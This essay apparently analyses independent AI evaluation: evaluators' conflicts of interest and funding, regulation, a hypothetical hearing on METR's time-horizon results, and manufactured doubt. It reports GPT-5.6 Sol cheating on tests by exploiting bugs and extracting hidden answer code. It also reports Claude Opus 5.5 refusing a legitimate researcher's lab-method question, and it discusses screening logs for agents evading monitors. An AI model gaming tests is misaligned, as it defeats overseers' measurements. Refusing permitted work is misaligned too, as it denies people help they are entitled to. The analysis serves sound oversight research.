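Teams this small can't work at many companies at once. METR has six people at Anthropic, more than a tenth of its staff, and has also agreed to two assessments at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but METR would need a separate team for each company.

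More staff would not fix every delay. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra in five business days and narrowed its questions to fit, but then got only four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

### Money and salaries

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding drive, more than the total contributions on METR's tax filing for that year.

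METR was already having trouble hiring before it secured these commitments. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider the problem was talent, not money. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. But Barnes also wrote in *Quick takes*, a post asking for donations, that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, especially given how fast pay at AI companies has risen.

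Several other organizations in or near the field have raised large sums. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports the size of Redwood Research's main grant. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, lists the donations it has received in *Funders*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the donors to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit.

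| Organization | Money raised | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 | Mainly private philanthropy |
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million in November 2025 | Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million in October 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million in commitments in 2025 | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and others |
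| Vals AI | $40 million in August 2026 | A funding round |

### Jobs, fees and access

Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had some contact with the companies. Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A former employee may still own shares in the company, and may feel loyal to it or resent it. METR has disclosed that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some AI company staff.

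A possible future job can affect an evaluator's independence as much as a past one. An evaluator who might double her pay by moving to OpenAI has a reason not to annoy OpenAI, even if she has never applied there. A firm that OpenAI might buy has a similar reason. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence that it values its independence, but OpenAI could make another offer.

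Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025 to get more firms to use Anthropic's products. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation didn't mention the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding evaluators. It said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. That is a fair defense of the fee, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator had to be a business partner, and the partnership could influence Accenture for longer than any single payment.

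Evaluators who take no fee still depend on the company they evaluate for access. METR has written that working with unreleased models and receiving free computing "incentivize a cordial relationship" with AI companies. Transluce accepts no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much to show it in the later assessment.

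New evaluators have even less leverage. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve a new firm's reports until the two have built a working relationship. Caution with an unknown firm is understandable, but it means the new evaluators the field needs start with the least independence.

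### Shared donors and prior beliefs

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It appears three times in the table above. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also finds that evaluators' funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. This matters even if donors don't interfere. If two groups depend on the same foundation, which chose both partly because it found their view of AI risk convincing, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

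TNW warns that if AI shares fell sharply, the next wave of donations for checking AI companies could shrink just when those companies were under the most pressure to cut corners. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets by one estimate, much of it tied to the value of the two companies. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide about $37 billion a year. The risk is mostly in the future, since the Facebook fortune already pays for much of the field.

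Some evaluators chose this work because they think AI might cause a catastrophe. Chris Painter, METR's president, has called the organization "humanity's preparedness team". As Moynihan argued about Team B, a challenger without doubts would be of little use. A regulator could match the challenger to the claim. Someone who tends to see danger should contest a finding that a model lacks an ability, and someone who tends to see hype should contest a finding that it has one, but neither should judge the dispute.

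The federal conflict rules that apply to FDA committee members would address only some of these problems. The criminal statute counts an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, but it covers a future job only once the person is negotiating for it or has an arrangement for it.

| Conflict | Would FDA-style financial rules reveal it? | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Yes, while the person still owns them | Toward the company |
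| Past job at the company | Usually only as an appearance issue | Either |
| Hope of a future job there | No, until talks begin | Toward the company |
| Fees from the company | Yes | Toward the company |
| Employer's partnership with the company | Yes | Toward the company |
| Need for continued access | Free computing might appear on a form, but the need wouldn't | Toward the company |
| Same donor as other evaluators | No, unless the donor has a stake in the outcome | Depends on the donor |
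| Strong beliefs about AI risk | No | Toward or away from finding danger |

The rules work best on shares, fees and partnerships. They would do little about dependence on access, which affects even the nonprofits that refuse the companies' money.

### What evaluators and OpenAI have promised

METR said in one report that, apart from access and free computing, it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. Barnes's fundraising post describes a looser policy, under which METR would accept donations from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers and keep such donations below half of its funding. METR may have tightened its policy, or it may not count a donation as payment. Its conflict-of-interest policy weighs "required skills and potential bias", so METR could still use an expert with a conflict if it can't find a replacement.

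Independence also depends on who can edit the written findings. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, so readers can take it into account.

A group of evaluators went further in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a rule that would exclude Accenture. The signatories may be self-interested, since the rule would keep out large consulting firms that compete with them for this work. It is still a good rule, because a firm can comply by choosing either the evaluation work or its other business with the company.

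OpenAI has said that companies and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI also reviews the proposed staff and can screen them for conflicts. This seems backward, because the company has a strong reason to screen out someone who might join a rival but much less reason to reject someone who hopes to join OpenAI.

Cooling-off periods raise the same issue. GovAI suggests them to keep evaluators from taking secrets to competitors. Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in either direction between companies and auditors, to protect the auditors' independence. Transluce's published summary of its terms with OpenAI doesn't mention either kind. A one-year ban on joining the assessed company would be more useful to the public than a ban on joining its competitors. But it would also make evaluation a less attractive career in a field that already can't hire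 enough people, so someone would probably have to pay evaluators while they wait.

### A European panel and a Californian registry

The scientific panel created by the European Union's AI Act could supply counter-experts. The European Commission selects its members, who must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission can also appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This is much closer to adversarial review than letting the company pick its own evaluator.

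The Commission sought 60 members in 2025 for two-year terms. That is a large group for this field, but it has to cover every type of systemic risk. The requirement of independence from providers excludes current employees, but it does not clearly exclude someone who plans to apply for a job at one next year, or who shares a donor with the evaluator whose work she is checking.

Companies in Europe can also hire outside evaluators themselves. The standards for these evaluators were still unsettled in mid-2026, when the European Commission (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be. Demand for evaluators may grow faster than supply. GovAI notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

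California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in September 2026. According to CNBC, one sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bills. A registry makes auditors easier to find and could be used to warn the public about bad ones. But it doesn't train new auditors, and it helps with conflicts of interest only if auditors must declare them and the state can remove those who don't.

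Freedman wants governments to license these organizations because otherwise they might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers. An evaluator that could lose its license would have a reason not to be too lenient. But it would still have an incentive to please the company being evaluated if that company chooses among the licensed firms and pays for the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would also standardize contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. Some of Brundage's coauthors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits, though these particular rules would bind the auditors too.

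### Who should pay

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, apparently for each company, since the proposal derives it from capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year. That is about 0.05 percent of capital spending. At METR's top advertised salary, $10 million would employ 20 people for a year, before any spending on computing.

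With a pooled fund, companies would no longer pay assessors directly or be able to choose friendly ones. The assessors would still need the companies' models and records, so they would have to have a legal right of access. Contributions tied to capital spending would also fall in a downturn. TNW makes a similar objection to philanthropy. The fund could keep a reserve, or charge a fixed fee for each model a company wants to release.

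Governments could pay challengers directly, as *Safety Cases* proposed. This would have helped the reactor critics of 1972, who had to raise much of their $200,000 themselves. Public money would also let an agency hire a university virologist for a month without making her depend on a company or a foundation. Recruiting full-time staff looks harder. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep people. His foundation funds the alternative, but he is probably right, because public salaries rarely approach $503,000.

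Pooled fees seem better for funding regular testing, because the companies that create the need would bear the cost. Public grants suit the opposing expert in a particular dispute, because the companies would have less reason to support that expert. Neither kind of funding would do much to reduce the influence of an expert's hopes of a job or prior beliefs.

### AI agents as research assistants

A small team of reviewers can also cover more material by having AI agents read for them. In the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files to review. If each had done nothing but read one item a minute for six eight-hour days on site, together they would have read about 8,600, or 12 percent.

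The AI agents they used instead were unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three as saying that the agents' output was often missing key details. Omissions are harder to catch than false claims because a person can check a claim against the original message but has no obvious place to look for something the agent left out.

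Reviewers can estimate how much a screening agent misses by rereading a random sample of the messages it dismissed. Suppose it marks 60,000 messages as harmless, and a person rereads 300 of them and finds no mistakes. The agent could still have misjudged 600 of the 60,000 messages (1 percent), because a sample of 300 would miss errors that rare about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This check is good enough to describe what the agents under study usually did, but not to support a claim that none of them ever tried to disable a monitor.

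Reviewers can test the agent more directly by planting known examples in the logs. If they hide 50 realistic messages about evading a monitor and the agent finds only 30, they can't assume that logs contain no such messages when it reports none. They would have to vary the examples, since an agent that spots an open threat may still miss a coded one.

Choosing the assistant raises another conflict of interest. The most capable models come from the companies under review, and a model from OpenAI might share the blind spots of the OpenAI agents it is checking. A rival's model may not, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to send its internal logs to a rival. Reviewers could run an openly available model on secured machines, which avoids both problems but may mean using a less capable model. If a finding could delay a release, a person should read the original messages behind every important claim,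 and the report should identify any conclusion that still depends on an agent's reading.

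## A worked hearing on an AI capability finding

In June 2026 METR tested how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and got three very different estimates depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The dispute is narrow and METR documented it well, so it is a fair test case for the science court procedure of written claims, cross-examination and a ruling on the facts alone.

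### What the time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It is not the length of time a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
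2. It pays professionals to do them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on an estimate.
3. The model attempts each task about six times.
4. Software and staff look for cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs.
5. METR fits a curve that links human time to the model's chance of success, and finds the time at which that chance is 50 percent.

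If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the curve gives a chance of success of 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own modeling choices, put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope the chance falls gradually, and a model whose horizon is 11.3 hours would still complete 39 percent of 24-hour tasks.

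These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol from METR (2026):

| How METR counted cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR did not call any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

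### The parties and their claims

This hearing is hypothetical. Suppose a regulator requires stronger safeguards for any model with a 50 percent horizon above 24 hours (three working days). OpenAI files the 11.3-hour estimate as a finding that its model is below the limit, and the regulator appoints a counter-expert to contest it. METR appears as a witness. No such rule exists, and neither OpenAI nor METR has taken the positions given here.

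OpenAI claims that:

- the model's horizon is about 11.3 hours when it obeys the rules
- this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is already on sale, a comparison that Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also makes
- a run in which the model stole the answer is no evidence that it could do the task.

The counter-expert claims that:

- the test cannot show that the horizon is below 24 hours
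- the model could have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated
- it would complete more of the long tasks with better software and clearer instructions.

The referee should get both sides to accept METR's three figures within a day. He would probably send back the counter-expert's last claim, as Mazur did with the first claims about the New York power line, and ask her to specify which software she means and how many more tasks.

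The counter-expert would ask METR for the transcripts of every run it marked as cheating, the reviewers' notes, and the results for each long task. She would ask OpenAI for the benchmark scores it shared and any edits it requested to METR's report. OpenAI had a right to review that report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI would ask for the tasks and scoring programs, to check for broken ones. It would also ask how often METR's reviewers disagreed about what counted as cheating. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private, so an outside expert under a protective order would have to inspect them on OpenAI's behalf.

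### Six questions for the witnesses

1. *How many of the tasks take a person more than 24 hours?* METR's January description of the test suite, METR (2026), lists 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. None takes more than 30. The figures of 71 and 270 hours therefore extend the curve to tasks that nobody gave the model. The counter-expert would also ask OpenAI about its training data, because the blog post *how to game the metr plot* points out that the task topics are public and that a company could train toward them by accident.

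2. *Who timed the long tasks?* People completed only five of the 31, and METR estimated the rest. It also ignores failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that counting them would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. On the other side, METR's analysis suggests that random errors in the human times may inflate leading models' horizons, and that correcting for them could cut the results by about 30 percent. Either correction alone would leave an 11.3-hour estimate below 24 hours. But if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, ErnestScribbler finds that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which could take this one to 26 hours.

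3. *How would the model score with OpenAI's own software?* OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool. Two changed settings had tripled this same model's score on ARC-AGI-3, so the counter-expert has good reason to ask. OpenAI could answer that when METR moved its tests to a new software platform, the horizons of three older models barely changed.

4. *Would the model have solved the tasks if it couldn't cheat?* Counting cheating as failure assumes that it never would, and counting it as success assumes that it always would. Discarding the runs assumes that it would do about as well as on similar tasks, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. A researcher behind a new test of cheating told IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that an instruction such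 as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. The counter-expert would ask METR to repair the tasks, clarify the instructions and run them again.

5. *Why does OpenAI's filing leave out the interval of 5 to 40 hours?* That interval covers the luck of which tasks METR included, but not errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve. OpenAI could point out that other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. It would still have to concede that 24 lies inside the interval.

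6. *What result would have changed METR's conclusion?* METR got figures from 11 to over 270 hours and settled the matter with other evidence, some of it from the company. That may well have been sound, but the judges would need to see OpenAI's scores to know.

### Facts and the purpose of the limit

More evidence could settle most of these questions, but not how to count cheating. If the 24-hour limit is meant to catch models that could automate research, a stolen answer counts as a failure, because it produces no research. If the limit is meant to guard against cyberattacks, breaking into hidden files is close to the ability that worries the regulator. Even then, reporting the break-ins separately would be clearer than adding them to a score for machine-learning tasks.

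Whether 50 percent is the right success rate also depends on the danger being assessed. An attacker may need only one success, while a company that wants to replace its researchers needs a model that rarely fails. But retrying helps less than the curve suggests. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

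The kind of task matters too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR later asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than time-horizon tests suggest. OpenAI could cite both to argue that a model with a 30-hour horizon on well-defined software tasks would still be far from automating research. That is a reasonable objection to the regulator's limit, but the hearing is about whether the model is below it.

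The judges could sign a statement like this:

1. Counting cheating as failure, the best estimate of the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours.
2. This test cannot show whether the horizon is above or below 24 hours. The interval includes 24, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.
3. The figures of 71 and 270 hours do not show that the model can do tasks of that length.
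4. Nobody knows how often the model would solve the disputed tasks without cheating. METR could find out by repairing them and running them again.
5. The regulator must decide whether cheating counts, because that depends on the purpose of the limit.

Neither OpenAI nor the counter-expert would have proved their case. Mazur thought rulings like this made judges unnecessary. But OpenAI has claimed in its filing to know the answer, so the ruling would have practical consequences.

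### What a better company report would already answer

A good reporting standard might produce much of this with less effort. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list what companies should disclose about tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, and think it would be fairly simple to extend the list to AI self-improvement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, then checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against that list.

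| Question at the hearing | Kind of dispute | Closest STREAM items | What the three reports gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sample | Factual | Number of items, with an example | No examples |
| Human times | Factual | Who the people were and how they performed | Human scores on a virology test in two of the three |
| Elicitation | Factual | Techniques, in enough detail | Full details in none |
| Cheating | Factual in part; the rest depends on the limit's purpose | Scoring method and quality checks, with no item on cheating | Not assessed |
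| Interval | Factual, though the certainty required is a policy choice | Uncertainty and number of runs | Labeled intervals for the virology test in one of the three |
| What would change the conclusion | Factual | Conditions that would falsify it | None |

An extended STREAM would therefore cover five of the six questions at least in part. All three reports came out before the standard existed, so companies have probably improved since. METR's publications already answer the questions about the task sample, human times and intervals quite fully.

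But STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could follow it fully and still run a poor test. Reed and colleagues describe a case in which a second test showed progress that the first had missed. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on the virology test when each question had a single correct choice. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later required both models to select every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 percent against o1's 35. A hearing would let a counter-expert demand that second test before the regulator decides, and would require the company to explain the result.

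### Published proposals

Several researchers want outsiders to challenge AI safety claims more formally. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose starting with papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list each safety claim and its evidence. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, a confidential panel of five to seven experts with no tie to the company would usually examine it and publish a statement on whether it is adequate. If no outsider can examine the evidence, the authors could not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold.

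The panel would resemble the judges of a science court, but nobody would be assigned to argue against the authors. The rules wouldn't cover the reports that companies publish themselves, where most capability findings appear. Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe a 2025 proposal for a conference track for refutations and critiques, which would give challengers a place to publish but no power to obtain evidence.

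Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, prefers a process like the UN climate panel's, in which experts discuss the evidence until they agree and the report records any dissent. This might work for general questions, such as how to count cheating. It would be too slow for judging a single model, since the climate panel publishes a full assessment roughly every five years.

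### Whether a hearing could keep up

The Atomic Energy Commission ordered its reactor cooling hearing in November 1971 and adopted the final criteria 109 weeks later. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median model to top Epoch AI's capability index held the lead for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times during a hearing that long.

This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because people keep using a model after it loses first place. A finding that a model can do something dangerous also remains useful, since its successors probably can too. But to release a model, a company needs a finding that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and that finding is weak evidence about the next model.

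A standing panel could save months by having its judges, referee and security clearances in place beforehand. It might allow one week for written claims, two for documents and new tests, one for questioning and one for the judges' report. Five weeks is tight but conceivable for the GPT-5.6 Sol dispute, because METR says a full time-horizon test takes at least one to two weeks. Five weeks looks too short for a claim that requires searching the company's internal records. METR's investigation of AI progress at Anthropic took 11 weeks, even without an opposing side.

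The regulator could also hold hearings on methods instead of individual models. The reactor hearing did this, and its limits applied to many plants for decades. AI tests become outdated much faster. Less than five months after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results, for which METR had added much longer tasks. A ruling on the old task list would already be out of date. A rule that companies must report the result under each way of counting cheating, and rerun the affected tasks after repairing them, would apply equally well to the new list.

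For disputes about a particular model, the regulator could require the stronger safeguards until the judges report. That would give the company a reason to hand over its documents quickly. The reactor owners had no such reason, because their plants kept running. The counter-expert would need a deadline as well, or she could keep the restrictions in place by asking for more tests. Restricting a safe model does some harm, but a regulator can lift a restriction after five weeks, whereas it can't recall a model once the company has published its weights.

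## Exaggerated threats and manufactured doubt

While judges deliberate, a regulator may restrict a model that is safe or allow the release of one that is dangerous. Challengers can make the first mistake more likely by drifting toward worst-case assumptions, and the second by manufacturing doubt about evidence of danger. Before appointing a counter-expert, the regulator therefore has to decide whether that expert should argue for restriction or for release.

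### How cautious estimates add up

Risk estimates can drift toward the worst case without bad faith. To estimate the risk of an AI-assisted attack, an analyst might multiply five independent, uncertain quantities, such as how many people would try, how much the model would help them and how many people a successful attack would harm. To be careful, the analyst may set each one at its 90th percentile, a value with only a 10 percent chance of being too low. The product is then well above the 90th percentile for the overall risk, because all five quantities are very unlikely to be that high at once.

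In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) analyzes this effect for log-normal quantities, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. Suppose all five are independent and their logarithms have the same standard deviation, σ. On the logarithmic scale, each 90th percentile is 1.28σ above its median, so the sum of the five is 6.41σ above the median of the total. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √5 × σ, or 2.24σ. This puts the analyst's answer 2.87 standard deviations above the median (6.41 ÷ 2.24), close to the 99.8th percentile, which the true value would exceed about one time in 500.

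If each of the five 90th percentiles is three times its median, the analyst's answer is 243 times the median risk (3⁵). The real 90th percentile is only about 12 times the median (3^√5), so the analyst has overstated it about twentyfold, even though no single estimate looks unreasonable. Team B's forecasts were also too high.

Some caution is still justified when the uncertainty is very wide. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix in which one member of an expert committee defends cautious assumptions at the EPA, explains that a risk can't fall below zero but can be very large, so a few terrible possibilities pull the average far above the median. If an estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, its average is 14 times the median and its 90th percentile is 19 times, so a figure that sounds alarmist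 may be only slightly above the average.

Analysts can avoid the compounding by combining the whole range of each quantity instead of only its high value. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) describes a growing use of simulation for this. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times to find the percentiles of the product.

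Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a danger look too small. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a seven-step plan succeeds less than 1 percent of the time if each step has a 50 percent chance of working. But if the attacker can try each step three times, and the tries are independent, each step works 87.5 percent of the time and the whole plan 39 percent of the time. Real tries are rarely independent, since someone who doesn't understand why a step failed will probably fail again.

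### What the tobacco companies did

The tobacco industry is the best-documented case of manufactured doubt because leaks and lawsuits exposed its internal papers. The UCSF Industry Documents Library holds 14 million of them. In July 1963, Addison Yeaman, chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo assessing how much damage a forthcoming US Surgeon General's report might do. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, the memo indicates that senior industry executives already knew smoking was dangerous.

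The Surgeon General's report came out in January 1964. Five years later, someone at Brown & Williamson proposed cigarette advertisements to answer the industry's critics and wrote that "doubt is our product", according to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, described its strategy to the institute's president as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch also quotes him listing calls for more research as part of this "holding strategy".

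Two books describe how other industries used similar methods. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces these methods from tobacco to the disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, which sometimes involved the same scientists. *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), by David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the federal workplace safety agency, covers makers of chemicals and other hazardous products.

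One way to manufacture doubt is to demand certainty. No study can prove that cigarettes caused a particular person's cancer, so a company that insists on proof can always ask for another study and keep selling its product in the meantime.

Another tactic is to attack each study separately. Suppose five independent studies each get a result that is twice as likely if a product is harmful as if it is safe. Someone who initially thought harm and safety equally likely should put the chance of harm at 67 percent after one study and 97 percent after all five (odds of 32 to 1). A critic can truthfully say that each study falls well short of proof, and readers who never see the five together may conclude that nobody knows whether the product is harmful.

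Companies also paid for rival research and publicity. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used internal documents to examine how the industry's lawyers helped choose research projects and how companies used the research to influence policy. According to the source notes for *The Parrot and the Igloo*, the industry's public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, put out a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". The item could well have been true, but it is no defense of cigarettes, because smoking can cause most lung cancer without causing all of it.

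The tobacco industry had argued that the evidence against smoking was too weak to justify a warning, but it later changed its account. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the Stanford historian Robert Proctor said that companies facing lawsuits now argued that everyone had always known smoking was bad for them. The companies were thus holding smokers responsible for their own illness.

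Honest counter-experts also attack weak studies and ask for better ones, so these methods alone don't reveal bad faith. Asking challengers what result would satisfy them, and whether anyone could obtain it in time, helps distinguish honest challenges from bad faith. The reactor critics of 1972 could answer because they wanted specific experiments, whereas one member of the 2025 climate working group was aiming for "reasonable scientific doubt".

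Doubt helped the tobacco companies because the government had to show that cigarettes were harmful. If an AI company has to show that its model is safe, an opponent could use the tobacco companies' methods against it by demanding certainty and attacking each reassuring test separately.

### A rule for acting under uncertainty

A regulator can reduce its exposure to both kinds of exaggeration by deciding in advance how probable a danger must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the cost of missing a real danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the regulator acts, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. It should act when the second figure is larger, which means when

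*M* ÷ *F* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

If a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, the regulator should act whenever missing a real danger would do more harm than a false alarm. If the chance is 10 percent, the regulator should act only when a miss would do more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and at 1 percent, more than 99 times as much.

An industry group mocked the EPA's caution by comparing it to an inflated estimate of how long a taxi ride to the airport will take. The National Academies appendix replies that a sensible traveler wants an inflated estimate, because arriving ten minutes early is much better than arriving ten minutes late. If missing the flight would be nine times as bad for her as waiting at the airport, she should leave early whenever the chance of a long delay exceeds 10 percent.

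*F* depends on which measure the regulator chooses. A filter that refuses dangerous questions costs much less than a ban on the model, so the same evidence may justify the filter but not the ban. *M* should include only the harm the measure would prevent.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports a molecular biologist's small comparison of how several models responded to questions about a laboratory method used to identify infections in patients. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while an older Claude model and four leading open-weight models all answered. The refusal inconvenienced a legitimate researcher and would do little to stop an attacker who could get an equally good answer elsewhere, although open models may not match the best closed ones on more dangerous questions.

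### A trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial was closer to a test of their capabilities than of their refusals.

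From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used in the trial cannot reproduce by itself. Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) succeeded in all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome.

Nine successes are too few to show much. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for much higher success rates. The experts and superforecasters they surveyed also expected much higher rates, predicting 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

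The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which calls for some caution, but other versions of the model gave broadly similar results.

Suppose a regulator decides that AI help becomes dangerous once it doubles a beginner's chance of success. If the uncertainty in the estimate is roughly log-normal, the interval implies about a 13 percent chance that the true effect is above two. The regulator should then require safeguards if a missed danger would do more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. The same model's estimate for the three core tasks is lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which implies only about a 7 percent chance that the true effect is above two. On that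 estimate, the regulator should require safeguards if a missed danger would do more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm.

These figures describe models that are now old. Companies released four new leading models during the trial alone, as a coauthor recalls in a post for METR (2026). *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The analysts read participants' notes and AI conversations from one core task and found that many people had failed because the models gave them wrong advice. Of 60 participants who had AI and got as far as requesting materials, the original count put 56 on the right track, but the reanalysis found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded.

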